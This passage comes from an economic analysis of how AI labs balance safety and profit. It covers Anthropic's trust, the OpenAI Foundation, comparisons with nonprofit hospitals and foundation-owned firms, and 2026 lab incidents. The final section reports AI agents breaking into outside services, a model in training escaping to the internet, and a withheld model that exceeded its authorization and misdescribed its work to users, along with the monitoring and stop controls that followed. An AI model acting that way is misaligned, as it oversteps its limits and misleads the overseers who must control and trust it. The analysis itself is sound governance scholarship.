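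The trust has always had limits of this sort. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that when Anthropic set it up, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online discussion from before the listing, raised the worry that such a trust might be "ineffective by design".

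A power to overrule the trustees can affect their decisions even if nobody uses it. Suppose the trustees want eight weeks of tests, which would cost the invented lab $64 million, but they expect to be overruled if the tests cost more than $25 million. They will ask for only five weeks to stay within that limit. Outsiders will see that the trust always gets what it asks for, and may overestimate its power.

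### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has broader formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints and can replace all the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, although it owns only about a quarter of the stock. Its safety committee can also halt a release, which Anthropic's trustees can't do.

But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need at least four of those nine to vote with them to replace the company's directors, and those four would be voting to remove close colleagues and perhaps themselves.

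The overlap has an advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its models. Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that a separate board, knowing less, might have to approve most of what managers proposed. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings is a sensible compromise, since he can learn about its plans without sharing responsibility for its profits. Two people in that position can warn the other directors but can't outvote them.

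### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had even more formal authority than it has now. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, had no duty to increase profits and didn't answer to investors. They dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had lost their confidence. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

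TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers. Microsoft made the threat credible by promising all of them jobs, and also supplied the computers OpenAI needed. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

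Suppose the directors rated OpenAI's value to the mission at 10 with its staff and a new chief executive, 6 with its staff and Altman, and 1 with hardly any staff. If *p* is the chance that the staff leave, dismissing Altman is worth

10(1 − *p*) + *p* = 10 − 9*p*,

which is more than 6 only if *p* is below about 44%. Once most of the staff had threatened to go, *p* was much higher than that. Bringing Altman back was then the better choice, even for directors who still thought that they had been right about him.

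The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. They hoped to sell some of their shares, but after his dismissal outside investors began to withdraw from such deals and considered valuing the shares at zero. After he returned, a share sale completed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

This doesn't prove that employees acted for money. Some may have believed Altman was better for the mission, or objected to a sudden dismissal that the board had hardly explained. One former director said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". If employees sincerely disagreed with the board, the crisis shows that the board lacked support, but not that profit took priority over safety.

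Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. He was right that Anthropic's structure is different, since its trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. But the directors they elect could do so, and could then find that staff wouldn't work for a replacement. The employees' formal vote on overruling the trust might make such a dispute more orderly, because both sides could count votes before anyone resigned.

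### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Hart and Zingales expected a company to drift towards profit because its shareholders feel little responsibility for what it does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that at AI labs the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", hard-to-replace employees and suppliers who also own shares. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary investors but gave large stakes to people who could shut the company down.

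According to the chapter, shares change what employees and suppliers want. An employee on a fixed salary or a supplier who expects to be paid in cash mainly wants the company to survive. A large shareholding gives either of them a reason to accept more risk for higher profits. Young companies pay with shares because they have little cash, and AI labs need unusually scarce staff and very large amounts of computing power.

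Suppliers have become more important to Anthropic since the chapter appeared. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Zvi, Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses what it has ordered. A slower release schedule wouldn't reduce those bills. On the day of the listing, suppliers including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google led a private purchase of $26 billion of Anthropic's stock.

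Anthropic could reply that it has several suppliers, so none has the power over it that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. The Class N stock that Amazon and Google hold also carries no general voting rights. Both arrangements help protect Anthropic against threats from a single supplier, but every supplier earns more when Anthropic buys more computing power, so none has a commercial reason to support a slower pace.

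The argument is weaker for staff, because people who are hard to replace can threaten to leave over safety as easily as over money. If a lab's best engineers would resign rather than work on a reckless release, *p* works against managers who want that release. Many employees join Anthropic because of its mission, and at least one has left because of the danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. But one resignation does little to slow a company with about 5,300 staff, and OpenAI's employees were powerful in 2023 because so many threatened to leave at once.

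The listing may reduce the financial pressure on staff. OpenAI's employees risked losing a rare chance to sell their shares if Altman did not return. Once the restrictions on selling end, employees of a listed company can sell on any trading day, so those who need the money have less reason to fight over a particular deal. They will also see every day how investors value the company's decisions.

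*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests two ways to change what stakeholders want. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, and according to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge. But three years is too short for dangers that take ten years to appear, and few people will accept a job that withholds much of their pay for ten years.

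The other suggestion is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has borrowed $2 billion this way, and the debt would convert into 10% of its stock. Before conversion, the existing shareholders' stake is worth $98 billion. Afterwards they own 90% of a debt-free company, and their stake is worth $90 billion, so abandoning the mission costs them $8 billion. The lab could use the borrowed cash to pay staff and suppliers who would otherwise want shares. However, someone still has to decide whether the lab has abandoned its mission, and few lenders will accept a low return to protect the mission of a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

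### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of mission guardians

A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by investors, that can put a company's mission before profit. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that self-appointed guardians can harm both investors and the mission. According to Fortune's report on the paper (2026), only three companies have ever let such guardians override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

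Ben & Jerry's is an American ice cream maker with a long record of political campaigning. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. The dispute hurt investors, and the board didn't get the result it wanted. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism.

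Fried and Reiter's argument is partly about accountability. Investors pay for a guardian's decisions and the public is supposed to benefit from them, but neither group chooses the guardian. A guardian with poor judgement can therefore keep making mistakes until investors fight back, and by then they may be angry enough to oppose the mission itself. On this view, Anthropic was sensible to adopt what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", the rule that let a supermajority of investors remove the trust's power.

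However, one failure is weak evidence about AI labs. Ben & Jerry's had a single owner with a much larger business to protect, and the issues Ben & Jerry's campaigned on had little to do with ice cream. Neither lab has a parent company, and the danger of an AI model is closely connected to selling it. OpenAI's crisis is a doubtful second example, because its directors lost before anyone could learn whether their choice would have served the mission.

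A guardian can also make large mistakes and still be better than none. Suppose each week of tests at the invented lab prevents $8 million of harm to the public, so that four weeks is the best delay for investors and the public together. Any delay shorter than eight weeks is still better for them together than none, so a guardian who overestimates the danger would have to choose more than twice the best delay to leave them worse off overall. Fried and Reiter could fairly answer that this ignores how investors would react. If a long delay drives capital to a less careful rival, the public may be worse off well before the eighth week.

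Businesses controlled by foundations offer a more encouraging comparison. Research discussed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds that these businesses are relatively profitable and suggests that the foundations help preserve a mission. The foundations seem to do best when their directors think of themselves almost as owners. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake gives its directors a reason to think this way. Anthropic's trustees have no stake, and when the chapter appeared they served one-year terms and two had left without being replaced. Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians who don't bear the cost of their decisions therefore applies more strongly to Anthropic's trust than to the OpenAI Foundation.

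### What the listing can reveal

Anthropic's first day on the Nasdaq, 19 November 2026, let investors price these arrangements. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price. At the close, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

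Buyers had been told not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", as The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports, but the price doesn't tell us what they made of the mission. A share's price is roughly what it would be worth if the company pursued only profit, minus the loss that investors expect from the mission. Very different beliefs can produce the same price of $97:

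| What investors believe about the mission | Value per share if the company pursued only profit | Chance that the mission affects profit | Effect per share if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is for show | $97 | 0% | None |
| It may be costly | $117 | 50% | −$40 |
| It will certainly be costly | $117 | 100% | −$20 |
| It will attract customers and staff | $87 | 100% | +$10 |

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what the shares would be worth without the mission, but investors' estimates of Anthropic's total value varied widely. According to The Paypers, some thought it was worth up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered that to $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and discussions moved to $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology stocks fell in early November. A $50 billion discount for the mission would be too small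 to detect among changes of that size.

The first-day rise is no more informative, because it may mean only that the banks set the price too low. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and about half of the institutions that applied got none. Founder control doesn't seem to put buyers off. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980 newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies can more easily insist on shares with extra votes, so the share structure may not have caused the better returns.

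Share prices are also a poor measure of the gravest danger, that AI kills everyone. Zvi observes that Anthropic's stock and its bonds would perform identically if that happened. Investors have no financial reason to pay more for a company that makes extinction less likely, so even very well-informed investors could put a high price on a dangerous lab.

Share price changes after the listing may be more useful. Suppose Anthropic unexpectedly held back a finished model for ten weeks, and its shares fell by more than the lost sales could explain. Investors might have learned that the directors were more willing to give up profit than they had thought, or that the model had serious faults. The price change would be more revealing if the trustees replaced a director with someone known to favour longer tests, because investors would learn less from that about any particular model. The fall in the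 price that day would roughly measure how much profit investors expected the new director to give up.

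## What older mission-led organisations did under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't operated under their current arrangements for long. American hospitals and foundation-owned companies have pursued missions while competing with rivals for decades, and economists have measured how they behaved.

### Hospitals that follow the money

Hospitals make a good test because nonprofit, for-profit and public ones often treat similar patients in the same city. *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz* (2025), given to a congressional subcommittee, states that nonprofits account for almost 70% of admissions to community hospitals and for-profits for 17%. Public hospitals account for the rest.

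Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied what hospitals did when some poor patients became profitable. In 1990 California began paying extra to hospitals where uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, accounted for at least 25% of costs. A qualifying hospital received $240 to $1,052 above the normal rate for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. A typical hospital just below the threshold could earn $3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients. Uninsured patients remained about as unprofitable as before.

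Duggan followed 397 hospitals, of which 209 were nonprofit, 104 for-profit and 84 public. Nonprofits pursued the new payments no less eagerly than for-profits, which is not what we would expect if their managers cared less about money. The programme led each for-profit hospital near or above the threshold to admit roughly 540 more Medicaid patients a year. The estimate for nonprofits was about 160 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds drew these patients away from public hospitals, whose share of Medicaid patients fell from 42.5% to 29.3% in five years. The public hospitals' share of uninsured patients rose from 37.6% to 48%.

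The programme also gave many hospitals a windfall. For every $100 they received, nonprofits' net worth rose by $85 and for-profits' by $100, and again the difference could be due to chance. Neither kind detectably increased its spending on buildings or equipment, and most of the money went into financial assets. Public hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut their subsidies by about as much as the programme paid.

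The saved money counts against the service view. A hospital that earned money only to treat the poor would have spent some of the windfall on them. A hospital with a fixed weight on poor patients might have saved it all, but it should already have been treating more of them. In 1990, Medicaid and uninsured patients made up about 22% of the nonprofits' patients and 24% of the for-profits'. These shares aren't adjusted for location, but they show no sign of a large weight on poor patients. The view that fits best is the constraint view, in which managers pursued money under a rule that stopped them from paying it out.

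Four years is a short time to judge savings, and a cautious manager might have been saving for a new wing or a bad year. Duggan also points out that hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most nonprofits. That makes them a better comparison than other nonprofits for AI labs, which get their money mainly from sales and investment.

### Nonprofits beside for-profit rivals

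Hospital managers can't easily turn away patients who can't pay, and sometimes the law forbids it, but they can decide whether to offer a service such as a psychiatric emergency room. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, therefore studied which services hospitals offered. They used annual surveys of non-rural general hospitals from 1988 to 2005 and sorted 45 services by profitability. They then compared nonprofit hospitals in markets where for-profits had a share above 15% with those in markets where that share was below 10%, controlling for size, teaching status and the local population.

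| Service | Profitability | Change in a nonprofit's chance of offering it beside many for-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 percentage points |
| MRI scans | High | +5.8 percentage points |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 percentage points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 percentage points |

Home health care and skilled nursing provide a further check because their profitability changed. Both were lucrative between 1993 and 1997, and nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit neighbours were more likely than other nonprofits to offer them. After Medicare, the public insurance for older people, cut its payments, those hospitals also stopped offering them faster than other nonprofits did. For-profit hospitals did not differ systematically between markets with many for-profits and markets with few.

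Horwitz and Nichols think Newhouse's theory, in which a hospital provides as much care as its budget allows, explains this best. Suppose a nonprofit earns $10 million a year from heart surgery, loses $6 million on psychiatric emergencies and $4 million on an HIV clinic, and so breaks even. A for-profit opens nearby and takes 40% of the heart patients. Surgery now earns only $6 million, so the nonprofit has to close the clinic or find another profitable service to pay for it, even if its managers care about HIV patients as much as ever.

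Nonprofits closed psychiatric emergency rooms where for-profits refused to open them, which doesn't fit two other theories. If nonprofit managers were secretly maximising profit, they would already be offering the most profitable mix of services, and it shouldn't matter who owned the nearby hospitals. If they cared about the total amount of care in the city, they would have opened the rooms that for-profits wouldn't. The finding favours the service view, though managers seem to value their own hospital's output rather than the city's total. A firm that weighs its goals against each other could behave the same way if its managers gave poor patients less weight when money was short, but not if the weight were fixed.

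The main doubt is whether the relationship is causal, because for-profit chains choose where to build and may choose cities where heart surgery pays well and psychiatric care doesn't. When Horwitz and Nichols looked only at changes within each metropolitan area over time, most of the results were in the same direction but almost none were statistically significant, perhaps because ownership changes so slowly. They accept that they haven't established causation. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found the same pattern in rural areas. It also found that nonprofits there responded less than for-profits to changes in a service's profitability, which is hard to reconcile with Duggan's result.

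Nonprofit hospitals keep some of their mission under competitive pressure. In a 2022 update that Horwitz described to Congress, they were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and 4.2 points less likely to offer profitable ones. For public hospitals, both gaps were about nine points. Both a hospital's ownership and the other hospitals nearby affected which services it offered.

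Falling reserves can have the same effect as a new rival. Nonprofit hospitals cut unprofitable services after the stock market collapse of 2008, according to researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*. The service view predicts such cuts when a hospital needs a larger surplus.

### When competition eases

If competition makes a nonprofit cut its unprofitable services, less competition ought to lead it to restore them. American courts have taken this possibility seriously. In the 1990s the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop a merger between the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The judge agreed that the merger would probably reduce competition but allowed it, reasoning that nonprofits wouldn't use their power to raise prices.

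Later evidence went against him. *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (Capps, Carlton and David, 2017) reviews several case studies in which nonprofit hospitals raised prices after merging. A nonprofit might raise prices to fund care for patients who can't pay, so Capps and colleagues tested for this using Californian data from 2001 to 2011 and three measures of charity care. When competition fell, nonprofits were no more likely than for-profits to increase charity care or to offer more unprofitable services. After allowing for size, they provided only slightly more unpaid care than for-profits at any time.

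National figures are similar. Tradeoffs' *How Charitable Are Nonprofit Hospitals* (2023) reports a study in which nonprofit hospitals' average profits rose by $16 million between 2012 and 2019, while their charity care fell by an average of $300,000. Their cash reserves grew with their profits. The researchers didn't count some other community benefits, so the money may have done some good elsewhere.

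These results favour the constraint view, or at least a service view in which the service isn't charity. Newhouse expected managers to spend on quality and prestige, and a hospital that puts its profits into a famous cancer centre is following a kind of mission, though helping the poor isn't the main part of it. Managers of an AI lab who wanted above all to produce the most capable model could likewise spend money on that goal that was meant for safety under the lab's charter.

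Weak oversight may be part of the reason. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were half as likely as for-profits to be taken over, so their managers had more freedom to put something else before profit. But takeovers were unrelated to nonfinancial performance, so managers who neglected the mission were no more likely to lose their hospitals than those who served it well.

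Nonprofits compare better with for-profits on safety inside the hospital. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said that staffing levels weren't safe, compared with 54% at nonprofits, even though the for-profits had much higher operating margins. Patients can't easily see how many nurses a ward needs, so this fits the theory that nonprofits skimp less on quality that customers can't see. However, the study compared different hospitals at one time, and more than half of the nurses at nonprofits also said that staffing was unsafe.

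### Companies owned by foundations

Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs, and the brewer Carlsberg are Danish companies with ordinary investors. A separate foundation controls each company through shares with extra votes. These foundations have no owners, and they give away much of their income, largely to scientific research.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other owners. The foundation-owned companies changed hands less often, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than other listed companies. Many economists would have expected them to perform worse, because no one at the top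 of such a company personally gains from its profits.

But foundation-owned firms may last longer because they were stronger to begin with, since a founder whose firm is failing has nothing to endow a foundation with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong firm has a 50% chance of lasting another 40 years and a weak one 10%, whoever owns it. If 80% of foundation-owned firms were strong when the foundation took over, 42% of them will last. If only 20% of other firms were strong, 18% will last. Foundation ownership would then appear to more than double a firm's chances even though it had no effect. Comparing firms of similar size and industry removes some of this bias, but a founder knows things about the firm's prospects that don't appear in its accounts. A fairer test would compare companies that went to foundations with equally successful ones that went to heirs in the same years.

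Even if foundation ownership does make companies last longer and borrow less, the studies don't clearly favour one view. Low debt suits a service firm, which can then manage with a smaller surplus, but it also suits a patient owner who wants profit for a very long time. Normal returns count against treating these companies as evidence of sacrifice, since a firm that regularly gave up profit for a mission should, other things equal, earn less. The constraint view explains the pattern at least as well. On that view, the company pursues profit, and the foundation insists on keeping control and avoiding ruin.

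Carlsberg's foundation also has an easier mission. It can sell beer and then pay for science, so most of its good works are separable from the business in Hart and Zingales's sense. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are also separable, but its power to stop a release is not. The Danish studies provide little evidence on whether a foundation would use such a power when doing so was expensive.

In 2007, as the large brewers were buying one another, Carlsberg's foundation changed its charter so that it could hold as little as a quarter of the company's capital, provided it kept most of the votes. Carlsberg then issued new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control by giving up a rule about ownership, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did when it gave up the profit cap.

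In 2025, Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts after the American company Eli Lilly had gained ground in weight-loss drugs and Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen steeply. Its foundation then pushed for a new board, and the chair and six other directors left. These changes may have been good for patients as well as for profits, but the foundation was clearly acting as an owner concerned about competition.

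### How far the comparison reaches

The most useful lesson for AI labs is to look for the effects of competition in activities that managers are free to drop. In hospitals, the effects appeared in such services, and a study of total spending alone could have missed them. At a lab, these activities might be long pre-release tests, research that helps rivals, and safeguards that customers never notice. A lab that loses profitable business could cut them while its charter and total safety budget stay the same.

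The Californian evidence is also a reason to doubt that labs will become safer as they get richer. A lab with market power could use the extra income to pay for longer tests, but hospitals with more market power didn't give more to the people their missions named. Someone has to make managers spend the money on the mission, or at least notice when they don't.

The comparison between hospitals and AI labs is weaker in other respects. Hospitals compete for patients who live nearby, so economists can compare similar nonprofits in cities with more or fewer for-profit rivals. AI labs compete for the same customers across much of the world, and there is no second market in which Anthropic faces only nonprofits. Public insurers also set the price of much hospital care, which protects hospitals from price wars but stops them from charging more when they lose money on a Medicaid patient. An AI lab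 can raise its prices, but its rivals can undercut it.

Anthropic needs far more capital than these older organisations did. Horwitz says the ordinary nonprofit hospital loses money on its operations in most years, and it can survive like that for a long time on donations, reserves and tax exemptions. Most of the foundation-owned companies in the Danish studies were mature and could pay for much of their growth from earnings. Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing power than it could pay from past earnings. If a few for-profit neighbours and a stock market fall were enough to make hospitals drop unprofitable services, a lab with bills that large probably faces much stronger pressure, though hospital studies can't be used to measure how much stronger.

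The harms also differ in who suffers them and how soon they are noticed. When a hospital closes its psychiatric emergency room, the people who suffer live nearby, and the city government can see the loss and pay to reopen the room. A lab that shortens its tests puts strangers at risk, and they may learn of it only after an accident. The clearest achievement of the foundation-owned companies is their long survival, but that is a doubtful measure of success for a lab, which could last for decades despite being careless and might have to stop in order to be careful.

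## What AI firms did when safety was costly

Economists could compare nonprofit hospitals across many cities and years, but for AI labs there are only about ten well-documented episodes from 2025 and 2026 in which safety probably cost a firm money. The firms supplied much of the documentation.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic told investors that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Zvi puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, so the newer models probably earned about $1 billion a week. A late release would lose Anthropic only part of that, because some customers would leave for a rival but many would keep using the previous model.

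In the three-firm example, competition could either raise the cost of each week of tests or lower profits across the board. Labs faced both pressures in 2026. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of a fixed amount of AI work at constant quality has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to TechCentral.ie. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%.

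Falling prices hadn't made Anthropic poor, though. By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026 and it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Hindustan Times reports that it then received about $79.4 billion from its share sale. Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that on computing over the next decade, but it could survive a delay of several months, so the threat of immediate bankruptcy wouldn't explain releasing a model too early in this period.

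### Rules that became looser

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape "has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

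The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives attackers a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI's model adds an independent 4% chance with its safeguards and 8% without them. Dropping the safeguards would raise the total risk from 13.6% to 17.2%. The total would stay at 10% only if attackers could already do with the rival's model everything they could do with OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to judge how far the two dangers overlap, and it would have a commercial reason to think they overlap a lot.

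Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. Not For Private Gain's 2026 list of OpenAI's departures from the framework includes no use of the provision, so OpenAI may never have lowered a safeguard under it. The provision still fits the constraint view poorly, because on that view a rival's behaviour shouldn't change the minimum. It fits the weighted-objectives view better, because a safeguard is worth less when it prevents less harm. It also fits the service view, because a firm that cared only about the total danger to the public might write the same provision.

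OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes in May 2026, but its older Preparedness Framework still applies. OpenAI said in the new document that the older framework remained the foundation and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer pause training for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported in its headline that the change was made "to avoid slowing development". In its October prospectus, quoted by TechCentral.ie, Anthropic similarly warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

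Firm A in the three-firm example keeps its floor until it can no longer break even. Anthropic dropped its pledge long before that point, so it looks more like the profit-maximising firm that sets its own floor and lowers it when the gain exceeds the loss of goodwill. But the exception for a lab with a lead also suits a firm that weighs profit against safety, because a leading lab loses fewer customers by pausing. It suits a firm that exists to make AI safe too, since the leader's pause delays the most dangerous capabilities for everyone.

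A service firm would still need to explain why it had given up on pausing when it was behind its competitors. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a rule common to all labs would. Anthropic could make the usual case for being at the frontier, that its influence there is worth more than a pause, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any refusal to pause.

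Weaker promises didn't always lead to weaker conduct. Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had a lot to lose by slowing down in the summer of 2026. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. Altman admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes and fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and research. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people who fell behind in a race tended to choose the unsafe option.

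OpenAI paused some of its training, but only after a serious accident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. "We wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards," it said in a statement quoted by Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

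In addition to the pause, OpenAI's stricter security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to its most advanced research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means 20% on top of the work being monitored, OpenAI needs another $200 million of computing for every $1 billion it monitors. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this cost continues and grows as OpenAI does more research.

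The timing fits Cyert and March's theory, in which managers attend to whichever goal has just fallen short. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet in May, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI still left its reasoning monitors off because, 爱范儿 reports, it underestimated the models. A firm with a strict floor on safety would have stopped testing once it understood that its agents were escaping. But OpenAI may not have understood this in time, and a firm can also become more careful after an accident because it has learned that the danger is greater than it thought.

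OpenAI had also slowed the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests, Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (1 September), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

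OpenAI's classification of Astra was a weaker test of the constraint view than it should have been, because OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for such a model but didn't describe them. OpenAI had promised to add the descriptions before any model reached the critical level, and Not For Private Gain points out that it hadn't done so when it classified Astra. It therefore chose the safeguards while preparing the release. It may have chosen well, but outsiders had no earlier standard to judge the safeguards against.

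On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations, with wider access due within days, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. Two months later OpenAI announced a product called GPT-6 Cyber on its *Safety* news page. A restricted launch doesn't necessarily mean giving up the revenue, because a company can restrict a dangerous capability for good reasons and still sell it.

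A second pause came in September. A model in training used a network fault to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. (That outlet dates the incident to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* has 2 September, but it also says training resumed on 1 October, which fits the later date.)

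An 11-day delay would cost the invented lab about $2.5 million of a possible $100 million in an easy market, and about $10 million in the most competitive one. All three kinds of firm might accept such a loss after an embarrassing accident.

OpenAI made a more lasting concession when it resumed training. It considered "frontier model training with no internet access" the responsible approach, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and it will keep to this until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. Its security tests had found faults in almost every service that connected its training systems to the outside world. Training offline is presumably harder for a lab that wants its models to do office work online, so this rule could hinder OpenAI more than the 11-day pause did. The rule is a real constraint while it lasts, although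 OpenAI decides when to lift it.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. The company wasn't satisfied with how well the model did at "staying within scope and authorization", or with how it described its work to users. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

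Withholding a finished model for weeks may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, even though Zvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on sale in late October. The problems OpenAI cited would make the model a bad product as well as a dangerous one, since a bank doesn't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of what it did. Much of the delay may therefore belong to *x₀*, the safety effort that pays for itself. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier Astra, so it lost only the extra sales that an improved version would have brought.

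The replacement came out two days before Anthropic's listing, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing could be a coincidence. If it wasn't, commercial pressure helped decide when the delay ended, even if safety was the reason it began. A firm that weighs safety against commercial goals would behave this way.

OpenAI has since promised more delays of this sort. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes protections for each stage of a model's life, from training to release. OpenAI now expects staff to build a "safety case", a documented argument that a model behaves as intended, throughout training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects this to slow its releases. OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Safety cases take time for every model, while an emergency stop delays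 work only when someone uses it.

### Anthropic's pauses and Mythos

In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these followed incidents in which the company's models had entered other organisations' systems, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do without an accident.

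Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models, and may have lost sales because some customers couldn't use it. This case is more informative because the company was acting on a danger it foresaw. In its June system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

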